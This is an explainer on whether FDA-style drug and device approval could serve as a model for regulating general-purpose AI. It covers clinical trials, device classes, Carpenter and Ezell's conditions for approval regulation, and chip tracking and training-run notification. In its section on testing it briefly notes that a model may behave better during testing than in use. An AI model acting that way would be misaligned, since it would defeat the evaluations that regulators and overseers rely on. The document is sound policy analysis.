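# Drug and medical-device regulation as a model for overseeing AI, from computing power to applications

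## How medical products are regulated and how AI reaches its users

Under medical-product law, a government decides whether a company may sell a drug or medical device, for what use, and what the company must report once patients are using it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency with about 18,000 staff, makes these decisions. Before selling a new drug or one of the riskiest devices, a company must prove to the FDA that the product should be allowed on the market. In most other industries, including software, companies can sell a product without prior approval and are held responsible for any damage afterward.

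Since 2023, AI researchers, company heads and politicians have proposed a process like the FDA's for artificial intelligence. The proposals mostly concern general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies use to build products. Whether the comparison is sound depends on the details of how medical products are regulated and how AI reaches its users, and the medical details are better documented.

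### One drug, from laboratory to pharmacy

Journavx is a non-opioid painkiller tablet made by Vertex Pharmaceuticals. It blocks a channel that nerves use to carry pain signals. According to FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots*, the agency approved it on January 30, 2025 for moderate to severe acute pain in adults. It went through the normal approval process somewhat faster than usual.

Every such drug is first tested in laboratory dishes and animals. FDA's *Drug Approval*, a teaching case about an invented diabetes pill, gives a typical minimum for this stage: toxicity studies in two animal species, a test for damage to genes, and checks on the heart, lungs, liver, kidneys and nervous system. The company then needs permission to test the drug in people. Federal law forbids shipping an unapproved drug across state lines, so a company that wants to send pills to trial doctors in several states applies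 for an exemption, called the Investigational New Drug application. It submits its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The FDA then has 30 days to order a "clinical hold", which stops the trial until the company fixes a stated problem, or a partial hold, which lets the trial start with restrictions. If it orders neither, the company may begin. In 2026 the FDA opened a pilot programme meant to speed up this first permission. A separate panel of scientists and lay people, the institutional review board, must approve the trial plan and how the researchers inform volunteers of the risks.

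Human trials come in three phases, and the FDA's *Step 3* gives typical figures for each. Phase I tests a drug on 20 to 100 people, often healthy ones, over several months to find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects. About 70% of drugs move on to Phase II, which involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. About a third of those move on to Phase III, which involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years, and 25 to 30% of the drugs in Phase III get past it. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases. During a trial, the company has seven days to tell the FDA of a suspected fatal or life-threatening reaction and 15 days to report other serious, unexpected ones.

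Before Phase III, the company and the agency normally meet to agree on the primary endpoint, the outcome by which they will judge the drug. For type 2 diabetes, it is the change in a blood test that tracks average blood sugar over three months. If the company could choose the measure after the trial, it would nearly always find one on which its drug did well.

Vertex tested Journavx in two randomised trials on patients who had just had a tummy tuck or bunion surgery. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting Journavx, a placebo or an existing treatment. Consultant360, a medical news site, reported that the safety data came from 874 participants in the controlled trials and another 256 in a study with no comparison group.

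The company then files a New Drug Application, which contains everything from the animal studies to the last trial, a proposed label, and a list of every factory and laboratory involved, including contractors. In 2022 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $3.1 million, though a small firm could get its first one waived. The FDA takes 60 days to decide whether the application is complete. For a new active ingredient, the review then lasts ten months, or six for a drug that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. Journavx got the shorter priority review, which began in July 2024, six months before the decision, according to the trade magazine The Rheumatologist. During a review, the agency's inspectors visit factories and trial sites and compare patient charts with what the company submitted. The agency may ask a committee of outside experts for advice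 but doesn't have to follow it. It then sends either an approval or a letter listing what the company must fix before it tries again.

The test for approval has two parts. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) sets out the first: well-controlled studies from which experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. The second is a judgement that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks when it is used as the label describes. FDA therefore finds a drug safe enough for a named use, not safe in general. This distinction matters when the product is an AI model with no named use.

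For decades, the FDA generally expected two convincing trials to approve a drug. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that two of the agency's top officials had made one trial plus confirmatory evidence the new default, and that former officials objected to how they had developed and announced the change.

After a drug is approved, the company must keep reporting harms, and the FDA can demand further studies or restrict who may prescribe a risky drug and where. The agency also controls changes to the label. When Vertex wanted to change the labelling of Journavx, it had to file a supplementary application, and the FDA's approval letter gave it 14 days to add the new text to any other label changes it had pending.

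### Devices: three classes, three main routes

Medical devices range from tongue depressors to heart valves, so the FDA sorts them by risk. Class I devices can do little harm, and most reach the market without review. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs and infusion pumps, fall in the middle. Class III devices support life, are permanently implanted, or could otherwise do severe harm if they fail. Software can also be a medical device. *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of the FDA as a model for AI by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, reports that only about 2% of such software is in Class III.

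Most Class II devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and either the same technology or a different one that raises no new questions of safety. The FDA then "clears" the device, often without any new clinical trial. This route is cheap and fast, but each cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next, so small differences can add up until a new device is very different from the one that was properly examined. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that reviews of the pathway have found this "predicate creep".

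A new kind of device has no predicate, so by default the law puts it in Class III, even if it is harmless. Through the De Novo route, the maker can seek a lower class by arguing that general rules, or rules written specially for that type of device, are enough to control the risk. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new Class I or II category, and later makers can use the device as their predicate.

Premarket approval is the full review process, used for Class III devices. The maker must supply evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective for its intended use, and cannot rely on its similarity to another device. The institute's paper gives a hypothetical example of AI software that finds a vein and guides a robotic arm to draw blood. The developers agree on a study plan with the FDA, test the device at 15 facilities with 50 patients each, and aim for 98%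 accuracy. According to the paper, the FDA accepts more uncertainty about risks when it allows medical software onto the market than it would for a drug, and relies more on monitoring the software afterwards.

### How the FDA got its powers

All of this developed without a plan. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned the sale across state lines of adulterated or mislabelled drugs, and left enforcement to a chemistry division in the Department of Agriculture. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, points out in its history of the FDA that this was a power over what manufacturers claimed about their drugs. The government had no veto, so a company could sell an untested drug as long as the label was accurate.

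From 1930 to 1937 reformers tried to get a stronger law through Congress and failed. In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a toxic solvent it had never tested, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than a hundred people died, including children. The FDA could seize the stock only on a technicality, because "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. A manufacturer now had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, although the application took effect automatically after a set period if the agency didn't object.

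Thalidomide led to the next change. Doctors in other countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with severe deformities. The FDA had refused to approve it, so strictly speaking the American safety rule had worked. The 1962 amendments added requirements that companies prove a drug was effective as well as safe, and that they wait for the FDA's explicit approval. Devices got their classes and their own approval process only in 1976. A 1992 law added industry fees, which now cover about half of the agency's budget, and a 2007 law required the agency and companies to publish some of their data.

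The Ada Lovelace Institute reads the record as showing that regulators get strong powers only after people die, and it argues that AI regulators should try to act earlier. The record also supports a less comfortable reading, which is that a legislature acting before a disaster has to guess at the rule, whereas in 1937 everybody could see what had gone wrong and which rule would have stopped it.

### From chips to users

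An AI product passes through more organisations than a pill does. The layers below are the usual ones, though one company may work in several. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centres, trains models, hosts them and sells applications.

| Layer | What happens there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Specialised processors supply the computing power ("compute") for training and running models | Nvidia designs most of the chips and TSMC in Taiwan makes them; cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google decide who rents capacity |
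| Data | Text, code, images and human feedback become training material | Publishers, websites and dataset suppliers hold it; the developer picks and filters |
| Training | A long computation sets the model's parameters, or weights | The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which also decides on testing and release |
| Hosting | Servers run the finished model, or a platform offers its weights for download | The developer, a cloud provider or a platform such as Hugging Face, any of which can cut off a customer or take a model down |
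| Applications | A company builds a product on the model, often adding instructions or further training | The deployer, which chooses the purpose, the customers and the human checks |
| Users | People put requests and act on the answers | The users, within the limits that the layers above have set |

Controls on hosting do little to limit the use of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. Once copies are on private machines, neither the developer nor the platform can recall them.

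Vertex filed one application for its drug and is responsible for everything in it, including its contractors' factories. If a hospital uses a chatbot to sort patients by urgency, no one in the supply chain could complete a whole application, because the deployer knows the purpose but has probably never seen the training data, while the developer knows the data but may never have heard of the hospital.

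Device regulators have some experience with components that the device's maker did not build. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes how the FDA wants every component of a device tested, reviews components it has seen before more quickly, and requires makers to either isolate open-source software of unknown origin from the critical functions or prove it safe. A general-purpose model inside a medical product is rather like such a component, but it is hard to isolate when it performs the critical function itself.

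### Where a risk starts and where it gets away

In their paper for the institute, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop distinguish between the point where a risk *originates* and the point where it *proliferates*, meaning that it spreads and nobody can control it any longer. An approval gate, which a product may pass only with the regulator's consent, is useful if it comes after the risk can be identified but before it spreads beyond control.

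Regulators can easily choose when to require approval for a drug, because the danger comes from the molecule or how the factory makes it, trials can reveal much of that danger, and the drug reaches the public only when the company starts shipping it. A product with many uses can still be approved in advance. Stein and Dunlop give the example of general software for dispensing drugs, which the FDA can approve this way because people understand how its faults could cause injury.

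Bias in a general-purpose model is harder to trace. If a model produces racial stereotypes, the cause might be the training data, how the data was cleaned, the developer's choices about the model itself, which users got access, or what those users typed. Several of these may contribute at once. Stein and Dunlop conclude that bias needs a series of tests along the chain, and that the dataset supplier and the developer should have a duty to look for it. Some bias will show only when the use is known, because a model may treat two groups alike in one task but not in another.

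The paper's other example is cybercrime. In 2023 there were reports of people using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to write code for phishing, the theft of personal details through fake messages. The paper leaves open whether that risk originated in training, when the model learned to program, or after release, when OpenAI's service accepted the requests. It also leaves open whether the risk spread through the public chatbot, the interface by which other companies' software calls the model, applications built on the model, or a leak of the weights. Leaving these questions open seems right. Unlike a toxic solvent, which does not belong in a medicine, the ability to write code is something customers pay for, and a developer cannot remove it and still have the product.

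The two examples favor putting the gate in different places. Context-dependent harms such as bias in hiring or triage are best seen at the application, but by then a flaw in the underlying model may already be in thousands of products. A general ability that criminals can use is best caught at the model, before anyone knows most of what people will do with it. Stein and Dunlop therefore want risks that cut across contexts handled at the model layer and the rest left to sector regulators. That is sensible, but for some risks there may be little or no time between when someone can identify the risk and when it has spread. In those cases a gate cannot work as it does for drugs, wherever regulators put it.

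### The analogy up to 2023

Proposals for an AI agency of this kind predate ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute dates them to 2017 and begins its collection with the lawyer Andrew Tutt's article "An FDA for Algorithms". Tutt based his case on the similarities between complex drugs and black-box algorithms, whose effects people can observe without understanding the mechanism, and between the crises of the FDA's first century and those that dangerous algorithms might cause. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later argued in *Wired* for drug-style trials of algorithms, with different levels of scrutiny, as there are for pharmaceuticals and nutritional supplements.

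These proposals concerned algorithms in general, and they remained marginal in policy until May 2023, when a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, told the senators that their first priority should be to require a safety review like the FDA's before a system went into wide use. At the same hearing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for an agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Marcus wanted to check the product and Altman to license the people building it, but both proposals would have let the government refuse permission in advance. The comparison with the FDA spread quickly. When a US federal agency asked for comments on AI accountability that year, 43 of the submissions mentioned the FDA. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, writing for the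 Federalist Society, called the approach a recipe for "technological stagnation".

Hardly anybody on either side had explained which parts of the FDA they meant. The Ada Lovelace Institute set out to do so in December 2023, with a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. Stein and Dunlop used Class III medical software as their main comparison and identified five features of the FDA's process: scrutiny that grows with risk and novelty, contact with developers from early on, wide access to information, the burden of proof on the developer, and a balance between safety and getting useful products to patients. They judged that the oversight of GPT-4 fell short of the FDA's on every dimension they compared, and recommended that general-purpose models require approval before release.

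Stein told Hendrix (2023), in *An FDA for AI?*, that AI differs from medicine in many ways and that the FDA's model mainly suits risks that clinical trials can discover. Stein also said that no one could exactly copy the agency, which has 18,000 staff. The paper does not claim that the FDA's approach is the best one for AI, and it leaves open whether AI needs a new agency.

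## What approval regulation assumes

The FDA's way of working depends on more than clinical trials. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) set out to list the other conditions and check whether each holds for the most capable AI models in *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of the agency and built some of the mathematical models of how it behaves.

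Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation narrowly. A regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. Much regulation involves inspection or testing without the power to refuse permission. The FDA inspects food producers, but most foods need no permission before sale. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, made developers of powerful models report certain test results to the government but gave no official the power to refuse a release. Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and the veto depend on each other: the regulator can't judge a product without the tests, and firms follow its testing rules because they can't sell without its consent.

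### Why a veto makes firms test

In a hypothetical example, a company has a product that is good with probability 0.6 and bad with probability 0.4. It earns 100 by launching and pays 20 in damages if the product turns out to be bad. Even a product known to be bad would make the company 80 after damages, so it will launch whatever the test result and has no reason to pay for a test, however accurate.

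Now add a regulator that approves a product only if it is good with probability 0.9 or more. (That bar makes sense if one bad approval does as much harm as nine good ones do good.) Untested, the product sits at 0.6 and can't go on sale. Suppose there is a test that passes 90% of good products and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 such products, 54 good ones and 4 bad ones pass, so the probability that a passing product is good is

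0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.93

and the regulator approves it. For the company, the test brings a 58% chance of earning 100, less a 4% chance of paying 20, which comes to 57.2. The alternative is nothing, so it will pay up to 57.2 for a test that it would have ignored before.

All of this depends on how good the test is. If it passes half of the bad products instead of a tenth, 20 bad products pass along with the 54 good ones, and a pass raises the probability that a product is good only to 0.73. The regulator must then refuse everything or lower its standard. If it refuses everything, the company stops testing, since no result could get its product approved. Repeating the weak test would work if the errors in each run were independent (four passes in a row would raise the probability to 0.94), but if every run misses the same flaws, the repeats add nothing.

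Liability can partly replace a veto. A product that fails the better test is bad with probability 0.86, so if a bad launch cost the company more than about 117, it would heed the test even without a regulator. This works only if courts can make the company pay that much and the company has the money. But American drug companies are largely shielded from liability unless they misrepresented their evidence, according to Henry and Ottaviani (2019) in *Research and the Approval Process*.

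The economists Henry and Ottaviani work out a more general version in which the firm keeps researching, at a running cost, instead of buying a single test, and everyone sees the results. The firm gains from approval whether or not the product is good, so it values research only as a way to persuade the regulator. It stops when the evidence is good enough for approval, or when it looks so bad that carrying on isn't worth the money. A higher standard for approval therefore means that approved products have more evidence behind them, but also that firms give up sooner after bad news, and some of the products they abandon would have turned out well.

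For this reason, a regulator in the model does better if it announces its standard in advance and sticks to it. Once a firm has paid for its research, a regulator that hasn't committed itself is tempted to ask for more, and a firm that expects this gives up earlier. If the regulator commits to a somewhat lower standard, firms do more research on doubtful products, and both sides gain. The FDA makes roughly this kind of commitment when it meets with a company before Phase III and they agree on the primary endpoint.

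Henry and Ottaviani also compare a strong veto with a weak one and find that the strong veto is not always better. Their example of a weak veto is the council that the American Medical Association set up in 1905, which screened drugs on whatever evidence the suppliers offered. It could decline to endorse a drug but could not demand further research. If research were free and delay did no harm, a regulator with a strong veto and a fixed standard would make no mistakes. But when research is costly enough, the weak veto produces greater total benefits for patients and firms, because an evaluator who doesn't pay for trials asks for too many.

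That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the people who decide whether to accept the product are also the ones it might hurt. This assumption suits drugs better than AI. A patient who distrusts a drug can refuse it, but nobody can opt out of a cyberattack that a stranger carries out with AI. The result also changes if the agency weighs the firm's costs along with the patients' interests. It may then do best to discourage expensive trials of little public value by setting a tougher standard, or to block research on hopeless products altogether. Henry and Ottaviani interpret the FDA's power to stop a human trial before it starts as a way to do this. The FDA put on hold 8.9% of the 1,410 applications it received in 2013, and later let about half of those go ahead.

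### The mistakes that remain

A firm usually knows more about its product than the regulator does. Carpenter and Ting (2007) model this in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*. The firm has a private estimate of quality, runs public experiments, and chooses whether to apply, test again or withdraw. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm. Its veto deters firms from submitting the worst products and lets it "skim" the best from a group that it would have rejected as a whole. But it can't reliably identify products that fall just short of its standard, so it approves some bad products and refuses some good ones.

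The model also predicts that, after long testing, bad approvals are more common among firms for which experiments are expensive, mostly small ones, because the regulator takes their willingness to keep testing as a sign of confidence in the product. After short testing, it predicts more bad approvals among large firms. Carpenter and Ting found support for this pattern in FDA drug approvals, though such data can't rule out other explanations.

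Approving a harmful drug and delaying a useful one can both cause deaths. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found double the rate of heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths to patients taking it instead of similar drugs. The physician William Wardell estimated that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, had caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting warn that nobody has confirmed that figure and that Wardell did not use a rigorous statistical method. Deaths from a missing drug are hard to count, which is one reason to expect an agency to worry more about approving a harmful one.

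### Why firms want the regulator's trust

Drug companies make more from new products than old ones, partly because patents expire. Even a rich company therefore depends on approvals it doesn't have yet. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this gives it a strong reason to behave well in its dealings with the regulator.

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004), an earlier model, supplies the regulator's half of the mechanism. The regulator guards its reputation for keeping people safe, and treats approval as irreversible because a recall can't undo the damage to that reputation. It waits until the benefit of approving outweighs both the danger and the value of learning more. Over many applications, it also learns how dangerous each firm's products tend to be. A bad record slows a firm's next approval, but familiarity speeds it up because the regulator has less left to learn. Up to a point,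 a familiar firm with a poor record can even get approval faster than an unknown one. Firms in the model submit products at a fixed rate and never change their conduct to win trust, so the claim that they respond to the regulator is plausible but not derived.

The prospect of refusal seems to motivate firms much more than the wish to be trusted. Once a drug is on sale, the company still owes the FDA any further studies it has promised, and its reputation is still at stake, but the FDA can no longer refuse to approve the drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of these commitments for drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 after five years. Long studies explain some of the shortfall.

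AI developers also depend on continuing to release new products, so the incentive, whatever its value, should apply to them. Being familiar to the agency would also be an advantage in AI, and the largest developers would have it even if no one bribed or lobbied the agency.

### Six conditions

Approval regulation works for drugs because of a good many facts about drugs and the people who make them. Carpenter and Ezell name six.

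| Condition | How drugs meet it | Frontier AI in 2024, going by Carpenter and Ezell's account |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law defines the unit, usually a molecule | Poorly |
| Identifiable firms | A named sponsor files the application | Well for developers, poorly for deployers |
| Tests that measure risk | Most harms are familiar and have known rates | Poorly |
| Visible testing | Trials need registration and outside staff | Poorly |
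| Visible development | Drugs are hard to sell in secret | Partly, because large training runs need large data centres |
| A supporting industry and professions | A manageable number of firms, with doctors, insurers and courts around them | At an early stage |

**An identifiable product.** A drug's molecule is the same for every patient, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of people and apply them to the next one. But after a developer finishes an AI model, other companies train it further or add software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, and either can change what the model is able to do. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the argument, Carpenter (2024) argues that if every variant counts as a new product, the regulator has too many to examine carefully and misses dangers, while if only a few count, dangerous variants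 escape review. Reports of harm are also harder to use, because a fault in one version may not exist in another.

An AI model can also be dangerous before it is released. Few people would want to steal a drug that failed in trials, but a thief who copies the weights of an unreleased model has the whole product. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should approve large training runs, or even the data centres that hold the models, before any release is planned. None of this has changed since 2024, because it follows from the nature of software.

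**Identifiable firms.** Approval regulation needs a company that has taken responsibility for the product. For a drug, the FDA holds the sponsor responsible, which is often not the company that discovered it. The makers of the leading AI models were well known in 2024, and at the end of 2026 a handful of companies still train the most capable ones. But knowing a company's name is a low standard compared with bank regulation. American bank regulators see hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. No comparable reporting or examination existed for AI developers when Carpenter and Ezell wrote. Far more companies use models than develop them, and they often lack both the expertise and the access to test what they have bought.

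**Tests that measure risk.** Many drugs strain the liver, so toxicologists know to look there, can measure the damage and know what tends to follow from it. Cancer medicine has a whole subfield on what its treatments do to the heart. With knowledge like this a regulator can reason as an insurer does. Carpenter's draft gives the insurer's basic formula, in which total harm up to time *t* is

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

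where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Y is the cost of one of them. Using it takes some idea of how often the events happen and how bad they are when they do. For liver damage, both are available. For a model that helps somebody to make a biological weapon, or takes over a power grid, there is no record from which to estimate either.

Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between being unable to put probabilities on what might go wrong, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and the deeper ignorance of being unable to list every possibility. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, is of limited help with either, because testers mostly try what they can already imagine. Banks' stress tests before 2008 had the same weakness, since none included a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during testing than in use.

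The AI regulator is worse off than the regulator with the weak test in the invented example, who at least knew that half of the bad products would pass, and so that a pass meant 0.73. If nobody knows how many dangerous models a test lets through, a pass has no definite meaning, and the regulator can't tell whether a model has met its bar. Fixing this requires finding out how often the tests miss dangerous models, not doing more testing of the same kind.

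**Visible testing.** A company can hardly run a drug trial in secret, because it needs the FDA's permission, hospitals, patients, and usually outside statisticians. Carpenter and Ezell point out that many important trials still go unreported. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers with its own staff, and in 2024 developers documented their tests unevenly and sometimes not at all. A regulator might know about a laboratory but see only some of its tests, or see every test of an original model but none of a modified version. A legislature could change this condition faster than the other five by requiring developers to register their tests and let inspectors see the results. The reporting duty in Biden's order was a small step in that direction, but it was revoked.

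Approval regulation assumes that regulators can see what is being developed. Patients want their insurers to pay, and insurers pay only for drugs on their lists, so a secret drug has almost no market, with marginal exceptions such as dietary supplements and home-grown cannabis. In AI, data centres come closest to filling the insurers' role. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that cloud companies, and perhaps regulators, could notice an unreported run. Carpenter and Ezell warn that this check could fail if better algorithms bring dangerous abilities within reach of smaller, less conspicuous computers, or if developers move to countries with looser rules. Relocation is a bigger problem for AI than for medicine, because a badly tested drug mostly harms the patients who take it.

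**A supporting industry and professions.** The FDA is one of several institutions that govern medicine. Doctors decide which patients get a drug, courts hear claims for damages, and companies keep departments to deal with the regulator. By 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had staff responsible for documenting how the companies assessed catastrophic risks, which is a start. But AI has no equivalent of the prescriber, a trained person who decides whether a user gets the product and can lose their licence.

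Carpenter and Ezell also suspect, though they say there is no proof, that approval regulation works best when a few large firms dominate. The rising cost of training is pushing AI in that direction, and approval itself might do the same. Research cited in Carpenter's 2004 paper found that small firms' output of new products fell more than large firms' after the 1962 drug amendments. Anyone who proposes an FDA for AI should probably expect it to favour incumbents, and should say whether the benefits justify that.

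### Conditions that regulation helped to create

Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI may not yet meet the conditions in the table, but that policy or changes in the industry could bring them about, so they don't treat the table as a reason to reject approval regulation for AI. They think the two most serious obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules on testing and release, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

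Drug law created several of the conditions it now relies on. "Investigational New Drug" is a legal category, and trials are visible partly because companies must apply for it. The science of drug testing developed alongside the powers of the agency that used it. So where AI lacks identifiable products or visible testing, this is partly because no regulator has yet required them. A legislature can define a product, even if its first definition is poor, and can order a company to open its records.

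Measuring risk is different because it depends on knowledge that a statute can't create. Carpenter estimates in a draft that it took medicine a century or more to learn what usually goes wrong with a drug, and how often. A government can, however, start collecting such knowledge. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could use lighter rules, such as model registration and incident reporting, to learn which harms occur and which tests predict them before anyone has to refuse a product based on those tests.

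They also doubt that competition between countries must lower regulatory standards. European drug regulators long accepted weaker experiments and less complete data than the FDA did, but Europe eventually moved towards the American standard.

Learning step by step assumes that there will be a chance to correct mistakes. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI risks might create a situation that is hard to escape, and that this could justify strict rules from the start. Tests are weakest for those same risks, so a regulator that held to a strict standard would have to reject many models without being able to show that they were dangerous.

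## Tracking chips and large training runs

A regulator can't examine a product it doesn't know exists. Medical law therefore includes tools for recording what a product is, where it is and who has it, without assessing whether it is safe. An AI model is harder to label than a pill, but the chips that train it are physical objects with serial numbers, and a large training run uses thousands of them for months.

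### Following a device, a box of pills and an ingredient

Most medical devices sold in the United States carry a unique device identifier. As FDA's *UDI Basics* explains, the first part of this code identifies the company and the exact model, and the second can give the batch, serial number, expiry date and date of manufacture. The company, usually the manufacturer, prints the code on the label as text and as a barcode that a hospital can scan into a patient's record. It also sends a description of the model to an FDA database that anyone can search. According to FDA's *Global Unique Device Identification Database (GUDID)*, the database holds only the first part of the code. A nurse can use it to identify an unfamiliar pump, but it doesn't show how many of those pumps exist or where they are.

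The FDA issues tracking orders so that individual devices can be found. FDA's *Medical Device Tracking* says the agency can do this for a Class II or III device if a failure would probably cause serious harm, if the device stays in the body for more than a year, or if it keeps people alive outside a hospital. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Tracking Requirements*, each distributor must tell the manufacturer when it received the device and from whom. Whoever supplies the device to the patient must send the manufacturer the patient's name and address, unless the patient refuses. The manufacturer must keep these records for as long as the device is in use and audit them regularly, and it can't transfer the legal responsibility to a contractor. It has three working days to locate a device that hasn't reached a patient if the FDA asks, and ten to identify a patient who has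 one. The records let the manufacturer recall a faulty device or warn the people who depend on it.

A 2013 law set up a more decentralized system for medicines. According to FDA's *What do I need to know about supply chain security requirements*, each package of most prescription drugs carries a code with the drug's number, a serial number, the batch and the expiry date. When a package changes hands, the seller sends an electronic record of the sale, and the buyer may not take ownership without it. There is no central database, and FDA's *Enhanced Drug Distribution Security at the Package Level* (2024) recommends that each company keep its own data. In a recall or a search for counterfeits, the agency traces the drug back to its manufacturer by asking each company in turn. The package-level duties took effect ten years after Congress passed the law, and FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply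 Chain Security Act* still excuses small pharmacies from some of them until November 2027.

Ingredients are harder to trace. In January 2008, American dialysis patients began having severe allergic reactions. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the search for the cause. Within about two days of the reports, public health officials suspected Baxter's heparin, a blood thinner. By the end of the month, the FDA had traced the active ingredient to a plant in China. Small workshops there extract the raw material from pig intestines, and middlemen mix batches from many workshops. Two of the middlemen refused to give inspectors full access. The Chinese regulator sealed some companies' stocks, and the trade magazine PharmTech (2010) reported that China turned down an FDA request to run a criminal investigation there.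 The FDA never found the original source of the contamination, but it still got the drug recalled, because a recall only requires knowing which batches are bad and who has them.

The FDA also collects production totals. Under a 2020 law, companies report each year how much of each drug and active ingredient they have made, which helps the agency see where a shortage might start, as described in FDA's *Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security Act (CARES Act) Drug Shortage Mitigation*. In March 2026, the agency published a list of companies that had not reported for 2024. Gomez (2026), in *Drug Amount Reporting*, counted more than 7,700. Most had let their drug listings lapse and may no longer sell anything, but 1,254 had active listings, which is a lot of missing reports given that companies have to submit little more than a number.

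### A registry for chips

A chip registry would be easier to start than drug tracing was, because so few companies design and make advanced AI chips that the registry could list every chip from the day it leaves the factory. The best medical model is the tracking order, because a chip works for years and may change owners several times. A device identifier alone only identifies the product, and drug tracing covers products that are soon used up. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, later owners would report resales and moves, and the last owner would report when the chip was scrapped.

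Chip smugglers try to avoid being traced, unlike most patients with faulty pacemakers, who want the manufacturer to find them. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers got more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true figure is uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from detected schemes. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and they can be diverted at any of these sales. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said that export officials had no reliable way of knowing where chips ended up after the first export.

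IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from another think tank, therefore suggests combining a central registry with a check on where each chip is. It favours timing a signal from the chip to a trusted server and back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that gets an answer within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Delaying the signal can make a chip seem further away, but not nearer. Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed, compared this with other methods in a study with two colleagues at Georgetown University. Only signal timing and physical inspection met their criteria, which included security against tampering. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them.

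The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make a mechanism of this kind compulsory for exported chips. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him in private that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. In November 2026 the bill was being considered for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

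*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone who claims no legal expertise, identifies a weakness in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill would accept "periodic" audits as a security mechanism but doesn't say that they must be unannounced. An owner who knows the date can make sure the right hardware is in the building. The criticism seems fair, and Congress or the Commerce Department could fix the problem with a few words.

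Even a perfect registry would show only where the chips are. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company, or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The cloud provider is better placed to tell which, because it can learn who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long without reading the customer's data. Banks already have to verify who their customers are, and drug law requires wholesalers to deal only with authorised trading partners. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Shell companies are an obvious way to evade such a rule, as they are in banking.

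### Notice of a training run

The registry and the customer checks show who could train a large model, but a regulator has to ask developers whether they intend to. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that regulators require advance notice of large training runs. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based on the certification of aircraft, goes further and would require developers to get permission before they start. In either case the law must define "large", and legislators have done so by setting a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

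Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate the count:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

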